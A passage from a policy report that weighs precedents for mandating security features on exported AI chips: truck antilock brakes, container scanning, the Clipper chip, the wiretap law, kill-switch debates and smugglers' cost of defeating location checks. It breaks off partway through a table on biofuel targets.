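Trescott used these results to petition against the rule. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 121; Air Brake Systems* (2011) records his argument that antilock brakes prevented jackknifing but came with an 11 percent increase in fatal crashes on fast rural roads. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, he thought the brakes kept bad drivers employed, because drivers who jackknifed a truck would previously have lost their jobs. NHTSA rejected the petition, citing the overall figures. Those figures support a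 modest reduction in crashes, but not the 320 to 506 lives a year that the agency had expected to save across all heavy vehicles.

### Whether the failed mandate helped

Defenders of early mandates can reply, with some justification, that the 1975 standard began the work that made the later systems reliable. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that some manufacturers had spent a great deal of time and money trying to comply and had largely succeeded. Engineers also learned about problems, such as radio interference, that had not shown up before mass production.

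The evidence after 1978 mostly contradicts this. NHTSA reports that American manufacturers stopped developing and producing antilock systems for heavy vehicles because of the Paccar ruling. One of them, A-C Sparkplug, went from making about 180,000 units a year before the ruling to about 500 by 1984. European firms kept selling the systems, and by 1987 about 4.5 percent of heavy trucks in Western Europe had them. NHTSA's account gives no evidence that European engineers learned from the American failures, though they may have.

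Opponents of later rules also used the failure as an example. When the EPA required cleaner diesel engines, Transport Topics' *Shades of the ABS Fiasco* compared the new engines with antilock brakes that the government had ordered before they were "fully developed". The editorial said truck sales had plummeted after the brake rule, though the mid-1970s recession must explain part of the fall.

California's weakened electric-car mandate survived until better batteries arrived, but when the antilock requirement collapsed, most of the American market for the brakes disappeared too. The most useful result of the 1975 standard was probably the court's demand for evidence from vehicles in use, which led NHTSA to design its trial of 200 tractors. The trial cost several million dollars, compared with about $400 million a year for the equipment that the 1995 rule required. A similar trial on exported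 chips could reveal ordinary faults before a mandate made every buyer depend on the mechanism, though it would take up some of the few years in which Ansari thinks a mandate is enforceable.

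## The law requiring every shipping container to be scanned

Inspections differ from truck brakes because smugglers gain when an inspection fails. The closest precedent for catching smuggled chips is a law about smuggled weapons. In August 2007 Congress set a deadline of July 2012, after which shipping containers could not enter the United States unless they had been scanned at a foreign port before loading. The requirement has never been repealed, but the government has not come close to meeting it.

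Lawmakers feared that terrorists would hide a nuclear weapon in a container. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its border agency, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), considered this unlikely but potentially devastating.

### A fixed date replaces a readiness test

Congress had been more cautious a year earlier. The SAFE Port Act of 2006 ordered a pilot programme at three foreign ports but set no deadline for scanning all containers. That was to follow "as soon as possible, but not before" DHS found that the equipment met several conditions, such as working at overseas ports and raising few false alarms, according to a text published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

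The 2007 law set the deadline two months before the pilot began. It turned most of the tests into grounds for delay, as the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* shows. DHS may extend the deadline by two years, and renew the extension every two years, if it certifies that at least two of these conditions exist:

1. Scanning systems are not available to buy and install.
2. They raise too many false alarms.
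3. Ports overseas cannot buy, install or operate them.
4. They do not work with existing systems where they need to.
5. Using them would significantly affect trade.
6. They do not give adequate automatic warning of suspicious cargo.

The 2006 law delayed the duty to scan until the technology was ready. The 2007 law instead set a date for the duty to begin unless DHS justified a delay, which is how a technology-forcing rule works. But it allows delay more freely than the Clean Air Act of 1970, which gave carmakers a single one-year suspension, and only if they had tried in good faith to comply. The 2007 law has no good-faith test and no limit on the number of extensions.

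### What scanning involves

Each container must pass through two kinds of machine. The first, a radiation portal monitor, detects radioactive material as a truck drives past. Some harmless goods, including certain ceramic tiles, are naturally radioactive, so after an alarm an officer uses a handheld device to identify the source. The second machine uses X-rays or gamma rays to make a picture of the contents. The law requires both because shielding can hide radioactive material from a detector, but the shielding itself may be visible in the picture.

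The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme's first two years. According to its report *Supply Chain Security* (2009), a container took three to five minutes to pass through the system, and a check with the handheld device added five to ten minutes.

Much of the mandate required wider use of existing technology, since both machines were already in commercial use. The exception was transshipped cargo, which moves from one ship to another without leaving the port. These containers do not pass through a gate where a scanner could stand, and they may be accessible only briefly. In April 2009, CBP's acting head testified that no proven technology could scan them. This part of the mandate was technology-forcing, but it gave inventors little incentive, because the law did not specify who would do the scanning or pay for it.

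### The pilot ports

The pilot began in October 2007 and grew to include larger ports. GAO reported these results up to spring 2009:

| Port | US-bound containers in fiscal 2008 | Average share imaged |
|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 86% |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 188,438 | 78% |
| Southampton, United Kingdom | 20,687 | 56% |
| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 5% |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3% |

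The shares checked for radiation were almost the same. The three small ports handled 2.4 percent of US-bound containers, while Hong Kong and Busan handled 16.6 percent. If each port had kept up its average rate for a year, the five together would have imaged about 13 percent of their US-bound containers.

The low scanning rates at the large ports partly reflect CBP's limited access. Hong Kong allowed scanning at one of its nine terminals and Busan at one of eight, and drivers could refuse to go through the imaging machine. Port managers would not let CBP try to scan many more containers, so these figures do not show that 5 percent was the most a large port could scan. Singapore, where 87 percent of US-bound containers were transshipments, withdrew before scanning began. GAO told Congress that by 2012 CBP had cut the programme from six ports to one.

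### Why the ports fell short

GAO found several practical problems. Port officials worried about radiation from the imaging machines. At Southampton, the terminal operator spent about $60 per container to move containers from trains to trucks for scanning, and stopped after about six months. Rain disabled a radiation scanner there, which reduced scanning for two weeks, and extreme heat caused trouble at Qasim. Some trucks drove through the imaging machine too fast to produce a clear picture, and one picture missed a third of the container.

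CBP could not order foreign governments or companies to help. British customs withdrew its officers after six months because the work kept them from domestic duties such as finding drugs. Hong Kong's port officials saw no benefit to their own security. For about two months, the terminal operator at one port stopped telling CBP which containers were going to the United States.

Congress had one powerful sanction, turning away unscanned containers. But 9.8 million containers arrived from 611 foreign ports in fiscal 2008, and enforcing the law would have stopped most of that trade. This made the threat no more believable than the threat to shut down the American car industry in 1975.

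A domestic rule did much better. By April 2009, about 98 percent of arriving containers passed through radiation detectors before leaving an American port. The comparison is imperfect because it did not require imaging, which is slower. Still, CBP could install detectors at American ports without persuading another government to cooperate.

The mandate failed because of ordinary logistics, and none of the problems GAO described involved a smuggler trying to evade the scanners, so no one learned how well scanning would work against a determined adversary. Many of these problems would not affect location pings, since a chip can answer a server without leaving its rack. But the pings would still depend on foreign companies, because a data center operator can disconnect a chip or keep poor records of which chips it has.

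### What full scanning would cost

By June 2009 the government had spent about $100 million on the pilot. CBP estimated that each scanning lane cost $9.7 million and that the world's ports would need about 2,100 of them, or about $20 billion in all. CBP admitted that this figure was rough.

In 2016, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published a more detailed estimate in *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*. Scanning at all 453 foreign ports that load US-bound containers would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years, or $150 to $220 per container. Using only the 121 busiest ports would cost $12 billion to $22 billion, but shippers would have to reroute 3 percent of containers. If other countries demanded the same checks on American exports, the totals could roughly double.

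Imaging every container on arrival in the United States would cost much less, $4 billion to $8 billion, and would not require foreign cooperation. But a weapon could explode in an American port before anyone scanned it.

GAO criticised CBP for not comparing the costs with the benefits. A crude version of that comparison is:

reduction in the chance of an attack needed to break even = cost of scanning ÷ damage from an attack

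Studies cited by GAO estimate that an attack on a US port would cause between $58 billion and $1 trillion in damage. At the lower figure, scanning at all 453 ports would have to reduce the chance of an attack over ten years by 38 to 55 percentage points to pay for itself. That is implausible if the chance was already low, as officials believed. At $1 trillion, scanning would have to reduce the chance by only two or three points, which it arguably could.

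Scanning would also prevent fewer attacks than its detection rate suggests. CBO points out that smugglers could switch to trucks, trains, private yachts or aircraft, which would become more attractive if the government scanned many more containers.

### Extending the deadline

DHS opposed the mandate from the start. Janet Napolitano, who became homeland security secretary in 2009, later said of the deadline that "we at this point are not going to insist on that", according to Security Magazine's *US No Longer Mandating 100 Percent Screening of Cargo Containers*. Congress left the law unchanged, although it conceded in the report accompanying its 2010 budget for DHS that full scanning was not feasible "at least for now", according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*.

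By September 2009 DHS had decided to give every foreign port the same extension, arguing that scanning would disrupt trade and that the machines did not give adequate automatic warnings. It granted the first extension in 2012. In May 2014 a new secretary, Jeh Johnson, extended the deadline to 2016 and told Congress that he strongly opposed the mandate, according to a port-industry newsletter from Naylor Network. In a letter of May 2016, however, he committed DHS to work towards full scanning, and the department asked for ideas on how to achieve it, The Maritime Executive's *The 100 Percent Solution* reported. He still extended the deadline again, to 2018.

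The 2018 date is the latest well-documented one. DHS has presumably renewed the extension since then, because the law would otherwise shut out almost every container. The requirement was still in the U.S. Code in 2025.

Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman who helped write the law, accused DHS of not making a good-faith effort to comply, according to Security Magazine's *U.S.-Bound Cargo Screening Delayed Until 2014*. GAO's findings partly support him. DHS had no plan for meeting the deadline and had not done the feasibility study that the 2006 law required, yet it had decided on a blanket extension almost three years in advance. But the problems at the ports were real, and even a more willing department would have needed foreign governments to agree.

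DHS was responsible for carrying out the mandate and also had the power to postpone it. The Commerce Department would have a similar dual role under the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, but it would have to make all three required findings to waive the measure, whereas DHS needs only two of six conditions to postpone scanning.

### How CBP chooses containers now

CBP now scans every arriving container for radiation, but it does so at American ports. CBO reported in 2016 that the agency also took images of the containers it judged high-risk, about 5 percent of those arriving by sea. That share may have changed, but GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) describes much the same system of selecting containers by risk.

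CBP's selection has four main steps:

1. Shipping companies and importers send details of the cargo at least 24 hours before loading.
2. Software compares the details with intelligence and law-enforcement records to help officers pick out risky shipments.
3. At participating foreign ports, American officers ask local customs officials to scan or open the suspicious containers.
4. If the local officials refuse, CBP can forbid loading or inspect the container when it arrives.

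By September 2024, 61 foreign ports were taking part. They handle about 72 percent of US-bound cargo by volume, though CBP examines only a small part of it. Choosing containers by risk requires far fewer scanners and officers than scanning every one, and it gives foreign governments less reason to object.

The best argument for scanning every container is that a capable smuggler will try to make a shipment look routine. If CBP chooses containers only by how suspicious they look, it may miss the most careful smugglers. Some random inspections would reduce this problem. No one has shown that the current system works well, either. GAO found in 2025 that DHS had not fully assessed its approach and lacked measurable goals for it. In a separate review that year, GAO found that CBP required inspection of all high-risk cargo without clearly defining "high risk".

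### The advanced radiation portals

DHS also tried to buy new radiation detectors before it knew whether they worked better than the existing ones. Most of the portals at American ports could detect radiation but could not identify its source, so harmless cargo caused many alarms. The department wanted advanced portals that would do both at once, at several times the price. In July 2006 it signed contracts with three companies to develop the machines and supply up to about $1.2 billion worth of them.

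Government auditors objected that the case for buying the portals relied on DHS's hopes for their performance rather than on test results. In September 2007 the auditors told Congress that the next round of tests had been biased. The DHS office in charge had run many of the test materials through the machines beforehand and let the manufacturers adjust the machines to recognise them. In real use, the manufacturers would not have a smuggler's materials to practise on. Volkswagen's engineers also tuned their product to a known test, but they did so to deceive the regulator, whereas here the agency that wanted the portals made its own test too easy.

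Congress had by then barred full-scale purchases until the secretary certified that the new portals were significantly more effective, and no secretary did. According to the article *Johnson latest DHS secretary to waive 100 percent cargo screening mandate*, the machines never worked well enough to deploy, and DHS ended the programme in July 2011 after spending more than $200 million. That was a substantial waste, but only about a sixth of what the original contracts allowed. A chip law could include the same safeguard by funding development but delaying any general requirement until someone other than the sponsoring agency had tested the result.

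### What the mandate achieved

The pilot produced some useful tools. CBP learned to combine radiation readings, images and shipping records on one screen, so that officers in the United States could check containers in Pakistan as the machines scanned them. Customs officers in Honduras used the images to look for drugs. Engineers also used the ports to try new equipment, including a mobile radiation detector meant for transshipped containers.

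The mandate contributed little to risk-based inspection, the most important part of today's system. CBP had been scoring shipments for risk since 1999 and stationing officers at foreign ports since 2002. It began collecting fuller cargo details in 2009 because of a different part of the 2006 law. The mandate may have hurt this work, since GAO found that the pilot made one foreign government less willing to inspect the containers that CBP considered most dangerous.

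Estimates of the mandate's cost vary with what they include. Republican senator Tom Coburn said at a 2014 hearing that the government had spent $2.1 billion on "a scanning mandate that we are told will never be met", SecurityInfoWatch reported. But that figure was for CBP's cargo programmes, many of which would have existed without the mandate. The $100 million spent on the pilot by mid-2009 is a better guide, though it leaves out later spending and the costs to foreign ports.

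The damage to credibility is harder to measure. Customs agencies worldwide unanimously criticised the mandate in 2008, and the European Parliament called for its repeal. Companies that prepared for it gained little from their spending. One Hong Kong terminal operator spent about $260,000 on a control room and computer systems for a programme that lasted 16 months there. Extending the deadline port by port would have favoured ports that had not bought scanners. The blanket extension avoided this but removed any reason for a port to buy scanners.

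Congress has since set a similar target for land borders, where the government controls the crossings. A 2021 law required CBP to plan for scanning all vehicles and freight trains by 2027, and the scanning programme has received more than $2 billion since 2019, according to GAO. Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026) reported that the share of commercial vehicles scanned rose from 16 to 27 percent between 2020 and 2024, and the share of passenger cars from 2 to 8 percent. At that pace, CBP would not scan every commercial vehicle until about 2050. Scanning could expand faster as more scanners open, since only 52 of the 153 large systems planned were fully working in February 2025. Some crossings have been harder to equip than CBP expected, and unforeseen construction problems have raised the cost.

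## The Clipper chip and the wiretap law

The favourite precedent of the Chip Security Act's opponents is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and had dropped by 1996. The container law failed because ports could not or would not carry it out. Clipper's critics feared instead that companies would comply, and that hackers and spies would also use the access built in for the government. A 1994 law on wiretaps is a better test of that fear because it was compulsory and phone companies built what it required.

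### The 1993 proposal

In the early 1990s, cheap encryption threatened to stop police and intelligence agencies from understanding phone calls, even when a court had approved a wiretap. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an alternative, a chip developed by the National Security Agency (NSA) that would encrypt calls strongly but let the government recover the key. Each chip held its own permanent key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would split its copy of that key into two parts and give one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office in the Treasury Department.

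A wiretap on a Clipper phone would have had four steps:

1. The two phones agree on a temporary key and encrypt the call with it.
2. Each chip also sends its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key.
3. An investigator with legal authority records the call, reads the serial number and asks both agencies for their parts of the permanent key.
4. The two parts together unlock the temporary key, which unlocks the call.

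The government made Clipper a federal standard in February 1994, but the standard was voluntary and other kinds of encryption stayed legal. Officials relied on incentives to encourage its use. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's Clipper devices to get the market started. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, and officials promised to approve Clipper products more quickly.

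Clipper is poor evidence about mandates, but it shows that government purchases and easier exports may not be enough to sell a security feature that customers dislike. Burga's plan for AI chips would use export terms in much the same way.

### Why customers rejected it

Civil-liberties groups did not want the government to hold the keys. Computer companies expected foreign customers to refuse equipment whose messages the US government could decode. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so most outside experts could not check it. Criminals could avoid the chip by buying other encryption products. The standards institute received about 320 comments on the draft standard, nearly all negative.

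In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the government's means of access.

The flaw Blaze found let a phone's owner stop the government from listening to calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that has long opposed encryption backdoors, is wrong to write that it "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", because the flaw did not let strangers listen in.

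His finding still counts against some chip proposals, though for a different reason. Clipper had to work against the phone's owner, whom the government might want to monitor, just as a location check has to work against the holder of a smuggled chip. Clipper's access feature failed to do this little more than a year after the government announced it. Secrecy had not prevented the failure, and it had kept outside experts from looking for problems earlier.

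According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, only one commercial phone ever included the chip. Few customers outside the government wanted it. The administration tried for several more years to use export rules to persuade companies to offer some form of key recovery, then largely gave up and relaxed the rules in 2000.

### The 1994 wiretap law

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act in October 1994. Phone companies were introducing digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones, so investigators could no longer count on tapping a suspect's line by attaching a wire to it. The Act gave phone companies four years to make sure they could isolate a suspect's calls, identify the numbers involved and deliver both to investigators at another site, if the investigators had a court order or other legal authority.

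The Act set a performance standard. It specified the results, barred law-enforcement agencies from demanding any particular design, and left the technical details to industry. A company that followed a published industry standard counted as complying, but anyone who thought that standard inadequate could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to change it.

The process was slow:

- **December 1997:** industry bodies published their standard, ten months before the deadline. The FBI then asked for nine more capabilities, while privacy groups complained that the standard already gave investigators too much.
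- **1999:** the FCC added six of the FBI's nine. By then it had postponed the main deadline to June 2000.
- **2000:** the D.C. Circuit sent four of the six back to the FCC because it had not justified them properly.
- **2002:** the FCC restored all four.

Settling what companies had to build under the wiretap law took more than seven years, although nobody doubted that a phone company could copy a call. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department one year to settle the requirements for chips.

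Congress authorised $500 million to pay for changes to equipment that phone companies had installed by the start of 1995. The FBI spent much of the money on switch makers' software, which phone companies could then use. Phone companies generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment themselves, unless the FCC found that compliance was not reasonably achievable. The June 2026 amendment directs Commerce to develop incentives for chip security mechanisms but sets aside no money for exporters.

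The Act did not require phone companies to decode calls that customers had encrypted themselves, so it did not address the problem Clipper was meant to solve. It also required a phone company employee to take part in switching on each wiretap at the company's premises. This protected customers from police listening without permission, but did much less to protect them from hackers who had already broken into the company's network.

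### Intruders in the wiretap systems

In October 2024, news outlets reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several American phone and internet companies and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed much of this. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to law-enforcement requests under court orders. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine affected companies. China denied involvement.

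Official advisories describe attacks on ordinary network equipment, often through known flaws that companies had not fixed. The public evidence does not show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, which look more like something valuable they found once they were inside. The harm could still be serious, since a foreign intelligence service could use a list of wiretaps to learn which of its agents the FBI has discovered. But hackers with that much access could have stolen many calls and records without the wiretap systems, so nobody can say how much of the damage was due to the 1994 law.

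A clearer case comes from Greece, where unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones in 2004 and 2005, including the prime minister's, by misusing wiretap software in Vodafone's network. Vodafone had not bought the full wiretap product, but an update to its switches had included part of it. CNAS has suggested that governments could require features in AI chips and leave them dormant until they are needed. The Greek case shows that an unused feature can still be dangerous, partly because nobody is watching it.

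The 1994 law also left it unclear how well phone companies had to protect their networks. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the law already required them to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership. A chip mandate could avoid this uncertainty by setting security requirements when it requires the feature.

### The case against built-in controls

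The Center for Cybersecurity Policy applies the lesson of Clipper to chips with a location mechanism. Companies would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips in military, government and business systems. Worse, the attacker might use it to disrupt or disable the chips. Makers eventually stop fixing old products, so flaws in older chips could remain for years.

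The argument about disabling chips relied on the Senate bill of 2025, which told officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center concluded that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. This goes too far, because the bill only called for a study of the idea, and the House's July 2025 draft dropped the topic. The Center had better grounds for expecting someone to ask for such a switch, since RAND and CNAS had both proposed licences that chips would need to keep working. RAND had also proposed limiting which other chips a chip could connect to.

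Nvidia set out its position in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber. He argues that built-in controls create a single point of failure, whereas good security relies on several layers of protection. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, governments and industry worked together to remove them. Reber argues that a law requiring a kill switch would instead make companies add a weakness. He compares a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps.

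Nvidia was addressing China as well as Congress. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reported that China's internet regulator had just summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, which gave Nvidia a commercial reason to rule them out firmly. But the episode also supports the computer companies' old worry about Clipper. If suspicion of hidden American controls can cause trouble with a foreign government, a law requiring controls could cost sales.

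Many of Nvidia's examples, such as medical scanners, self-driving cars and games consoles, would fall outside the present bill, because the U.S. House of Representatives text of June 2026 excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers. Its requirements also would not apply to chips inside the United States. A flaw could still reach American users if Nvidia put the same software on every chip, so the exclusion protects them only if the location feature is absent or switched off on chips in the United States.

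Nvidia also distinguishes hardware controls from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. In December 2025, Nvidia described its monitoring software as optional. The software, now named Fleet Intelligence, collects data on each chip's condition and uses cryptographic checks to confirm that the chip is genuine. According to TechSpot, the software can show where a chip is operating but cannot disable the chip or change how it works.

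When Nvidia announced its requirement for overseas cloud firms on 30 November 2026, the location software already covered more than 100,000 data center chips. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that the software would help detect and prevent smuggling, but no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia can still consistently oppose a kill switch, but it can no longer easily argue that location software is acceptable only when customers are free to refuse it.

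### Does the bill ban kill switches?

Supporters often say it does. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged House members to vote for the bill, said one clause "ensures" the required mechanisms will not affect how chips work. CSIS described a draft as prohibiting features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process.

Both descriptions overstate the clause. In the June 2026 text, it also covers geofences, which would make a chip work only in approved places, and mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The bill does not order Commerce to require any of these, but it does not clearly prohibit the department from doing so.

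This gap matters because another provision would let Commerce require "enhanced" mechanisms later, after studying ways to prevent tampering and any other method it considers appropriate to prevent "unauthorized use". A kill switch could fit that description. A court might still decide that Congress plainly did not want one, and Commerce would have to give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks. But if supporters want a ban, they could change a few words so that nothing in the measure "authorises" Commerce to require a kill switch.

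### How much of the analogy applies to location checks

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location pings, unlike Clipper, need no new hardware, give no access to data, and would be run openly by companies.

The most important difference is that Clipper's escrowed keys could reveal the contents of calls, while a chip's signed reply to a ping contains nothing about the work the chip is doing. Even someone who read every reply would not learn what a customer's AI model contained.

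Using software also helps, because a company can correct a flaw with an update, whereas Clipper's design was fixed in the chip. But new software can introduce flaws, especially if it answers messages from outside. The added risk should be small for customers who already let their chips send signed reports and operating data to Nvidia. It would be larger for customers who keep their chips off the internet, though the bill would let Commerce accept on-site audits instead.

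The Fund is less convincing about who would hold the information. It says location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June 2026 text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip that is exported, and require companies to supply the information. Tech Policy Press warned in 2025 that a tracking system could do more to "broadcast sensitive locations" than to protect them.

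The wiretap intrusions make this a reasonable concern. A large data center is hard to hide, so its location may be of little use to a spy. A list of who holds which chips would be more useful, and smugglers could learn from a list of chips under investigation that officials were about to act. The system's operator could reduce the damage from a theft by keeping only the result of each check, deleting old results and storing the investigators' files elsewhere.

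Location checks would also be harder than Clipper to avoid by switching products. A criminal who disliked Clipper could use another form of encryption that was just as good, but a smuggler who wants Nvidia's best chips has to take them with whatever Nvidia has built in.

### How much applies to licences and off-switches

The opponents' analogy is much stronger for offline licensing, in which a chip stops or slows down unless its owner renews a digital licence. Like Clipper, it depends on secret keys that somebody must guard for years. Smugglers could forge licences if the signing key were stolen. If an attack or a technical failure kept the issuer from signing new licences, legitimate customers' chips would stop or slow down as their existing ones ran out.

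Clipper's designers split each key between two agencies to make theft and abuse harder. The same idea could protect a licensing key, but it has a cost. Suppose each key holder has a 1 percent chance a year of losing its part to a thief, and a 1 percent chance of being unable to sign when licences are due. If these events are independent, the yearly risks are:

| Who must sign | Thief can forge licences | Honest owners cannot renew |
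|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two holders | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three holders | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two holders to sign instead of one makes theft much less likely but nearly doubles the chance that honest owners cannot renew their licenses. An unavailable agency would only have delayed a wiretap under Clipper, but under licensing it could cause a data center to shut down. Letting any two of three holders sign reduces both risks, provided the holders do not share a weakness. The numbers are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that holders fail independently, since the same group of hackers got into at least nine phone companies.

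A remotely controlled off switch would be even more dangerous. Nvidia's objection to a single point of failure fully applies to it, because an attacker who gained control of the switch could stop many chips at once. With offline licensing, chips would keep running until their current licences were used up, so the issuer would have time to repair a fault. Licences covering three months of normal work would give honest customers a useful margin, but they would also give a smuggler up to three months of use from each stolen chip.

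## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the earlier mandates with the two kinds of chip proposal. It includes Clipper, although that was voluntary, because opponents of chip mandates often cite it.

| Case | Maturity at the start | Objective test | Who had to act | Who gained by defeating it | Way back if it failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic converter (1970) | Prototype | Yes | Carmakers | Carmakers, from delay | One-year suspension with interim limits | Worked, but the full limits came years late |
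| Diesel exhaust limits (1980s to 2015) | Mostly in commercial use | Yes, but easy to recognise | Engine makers and carmakers | The same companies | Recalls and better tests | Widespread cheating, then much cleaner cars |
| California's electric cars (1990) | Prototype | Yes | Large carmakers | Carmakers, from delay | Regulator could revise the quotas | Reached the 2003 quota in 2021 |
| Air bags (early 1970s) | Prototype | No | Carmakers | Carmakers, from delay | Seat belts | Compulsory 22 years late |
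| Truck antilock brakes (1975) | In use on some vehicles, but not on trucks at scale | Yes, but impracticable | Truck makers | Owners who disconnected them | Piecemeal revisions | Struck down in 1978, back in 1997 |
| Clipper chip (1993) | New product | No, because the design was secret | Nobody | People avoiding wiretaps | Officials could drop it | Few buyers |
| Wiretap law (1994) | Old method, new networks | Disputed until 2002 | Phone companies | Suspects | Extensions | Built late, and a possible target for hackers |
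| Container scanning (2007) | Mostly in commercial use | Yes | Foreign ports | Smugglers | Unlimited two-year extensions | Never carried out |
| Location checks on chips | Prototype | For distance only | Exporters and chip designers | Smugglers and their customers | Commerce Department waiver | Not yet law |
| Unbuilt chip features | Not yet built | No | Chip designers | Smugglers, chip owners, rival states | Hard to remove from finished chips | No mandate yet |

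Maturity is a poor predictor of whether a mandate succeeds. Container scanning relied mostly on machines that ports could already buy, yet it failed more completely than any other mandate in the table. The catalytic converter was only a prototype in 1970, and it succeeded. Arguments for or against a chip mandate therefore need to rest on more than whether the technology is new or has been shown to work.

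The converter's biggest advantage was that the law applied to companies that could do the work and badly wanted to keep selling cars in America. Foreign ports had no comparable reason to buy scanners. An objective test also helps, since air bags stalled for lack of one. But diesel engines passed an objective test for years while polluting heavily on the road.

It also matters how a mandate can be relaxed when the technology isn't ready. California loosened its quotas when batteries were too weak in the 1990s, and its mandate survived, whereas the truck-brake standard did not survive a court challenge. The container law was too easy to relax because officials could postpone the deadline indefinitely, which removed the pressure on everyone to meet it.

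Eight cases can't prove much, especially since people remember them for going unusually well or badly. The favourable conditions also tend to occur together. A company with the skill to solve a problem usually has a brand and factories that a regulator can threaten, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered most.

### How much an adversary changes

Pollution control can tolerate a lot of failure. Suppose all cars are equally dirty, 80 percent of them have a converter, and each converter removes 90 percent of its car's pollution. Together the converters remove 72 percent of the total. If one converter in ten stops working, they still remove about 65 percent.

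A security feature can fail all at once. Suppose a chip's location check blocks nine of the ten ways to fool it. The check would stop 90 percent of smugglers if they chose a method at random, but they will look for the one that works. Once one smuggler finds it, others can buy or copy it. The check might then stop almost nobody, although it would still pass nine tests out of ten.

Volkswagen's software complicates this contrast, because a single trick undid much of the benefit of an exhaust rule in millions of cars. Whether a rule concerns pollution or security matters less than whether somebody who gains by defeating it can do so cheaply and repeatedly. For a smuggler, the cost is roughly:

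extra cost per chip = cost of finding the attack ÷ number of chips + cost of using it on each chip

Suppose finding a firmware flaw costs $1 million and using it costs nothing. Spread over 600 chips, that is about $1,700 per chip. Supporters of the Chip Security Act cite an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, and spread over that many, it is about $7 per chip. An attack that requires $10,000 of laboratory work on every chip costs $10,000 per chip however many are attacked, which is 40 percent of the $25,000 that Burga assumes a chip costs.

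Smugglers can afford to spend a good deal on attacks. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites a March 2026 Justice Department case about a plot to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. At about $283,000 each, the 600 items may have been servers containing several chips. Either way, a $1 million attack would have cost 0.6 percent of the value of the goods.

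Defenders of imperfect mechanisms reply that they still raise smugglers' costs and give investigators leads, which is what CSET expects of location checks. The argument about leads is stronger than it first appears, because smugglers move chips in bulk. Suppose each diverted chip has a 1 percent chance of giving itself away, perhaps because a later buyer connects it to the internet without disabling the check. If these slips are independent, the chance that at least one chip in a shipment of 600 does so is:

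1 − 0.99^600 ≈ 99.8 percent

The result depends heavily on each chip's chance of exposure being independent of the others. If the only thing that could expose the chips is a patch for the flaw the smugglers are using, they will all be exposed or all stay hidden, and the chance of exposing the shipment is still about 1 percent. A location system is therefore more useful if it gives smugglers many separate opportunities to make a mistake. Repeated pings, surprise inspections and checks on resale records would do this better than one sophisticated lock.

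IFP compares the market for AI to the market for used cars before the odometer, when buyers could not tell how far a car had travelled. It uses the comparison to argue that trustworthy information helps honest sellers, but the comparison also supports partial security. Dishonest sellers have long wound odometers back, yet buyers still find odometers useful, partly because a rolled-back reading may conflict with the car's service records.

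Critics cited by CSIS say that smugglers could fool location checks with virtual private networks, proxies or artificial delays. These tricks can defeat methods that infer a location from an internet address, but with timed pings they only make a chip look farther from the server that sends them. To make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore, a smuggler would need to do more, for example by putting a copy of the chip's secret key on a machine in Singapore.

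CSIS makes two better objections. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip's failure to reply is weak evidence that it was smuggled. Chinese developers can also rent computing power from American cloud companies without importing any chips, so even a perfect tracker would have limited effect. Ansari considers it technically straightforward for any one cloud company to check who its customers are. But a customer refused by one company can divide the work among several others.

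The adversary objection applies much more strongly to off-switches than to location checks. Even an imperfect location check can give investigators somewhere to look. An off-switch is supposed to make a smuggled chip useless. If smugglers can bypass it, the chip is as valuable to them as before, while honest owners still face the risk of an accidental shutdown.

### Putting the pressure on the right company

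A court case about fuel shows why it matters who has to act. In 2007 Congress required refiners and fuel importers to buy rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, made from sources such as switchgrass and farm waste. Nobody was yet producing it commercially. Congress anticipated a shortfall, so it told the EPA to forecast production each year and lower the target to match.

The EPA had to base its forecast on one from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), a government statistics agency. The figures below are in millions of gallons.

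| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's original target | 100 | 250 | 500 |
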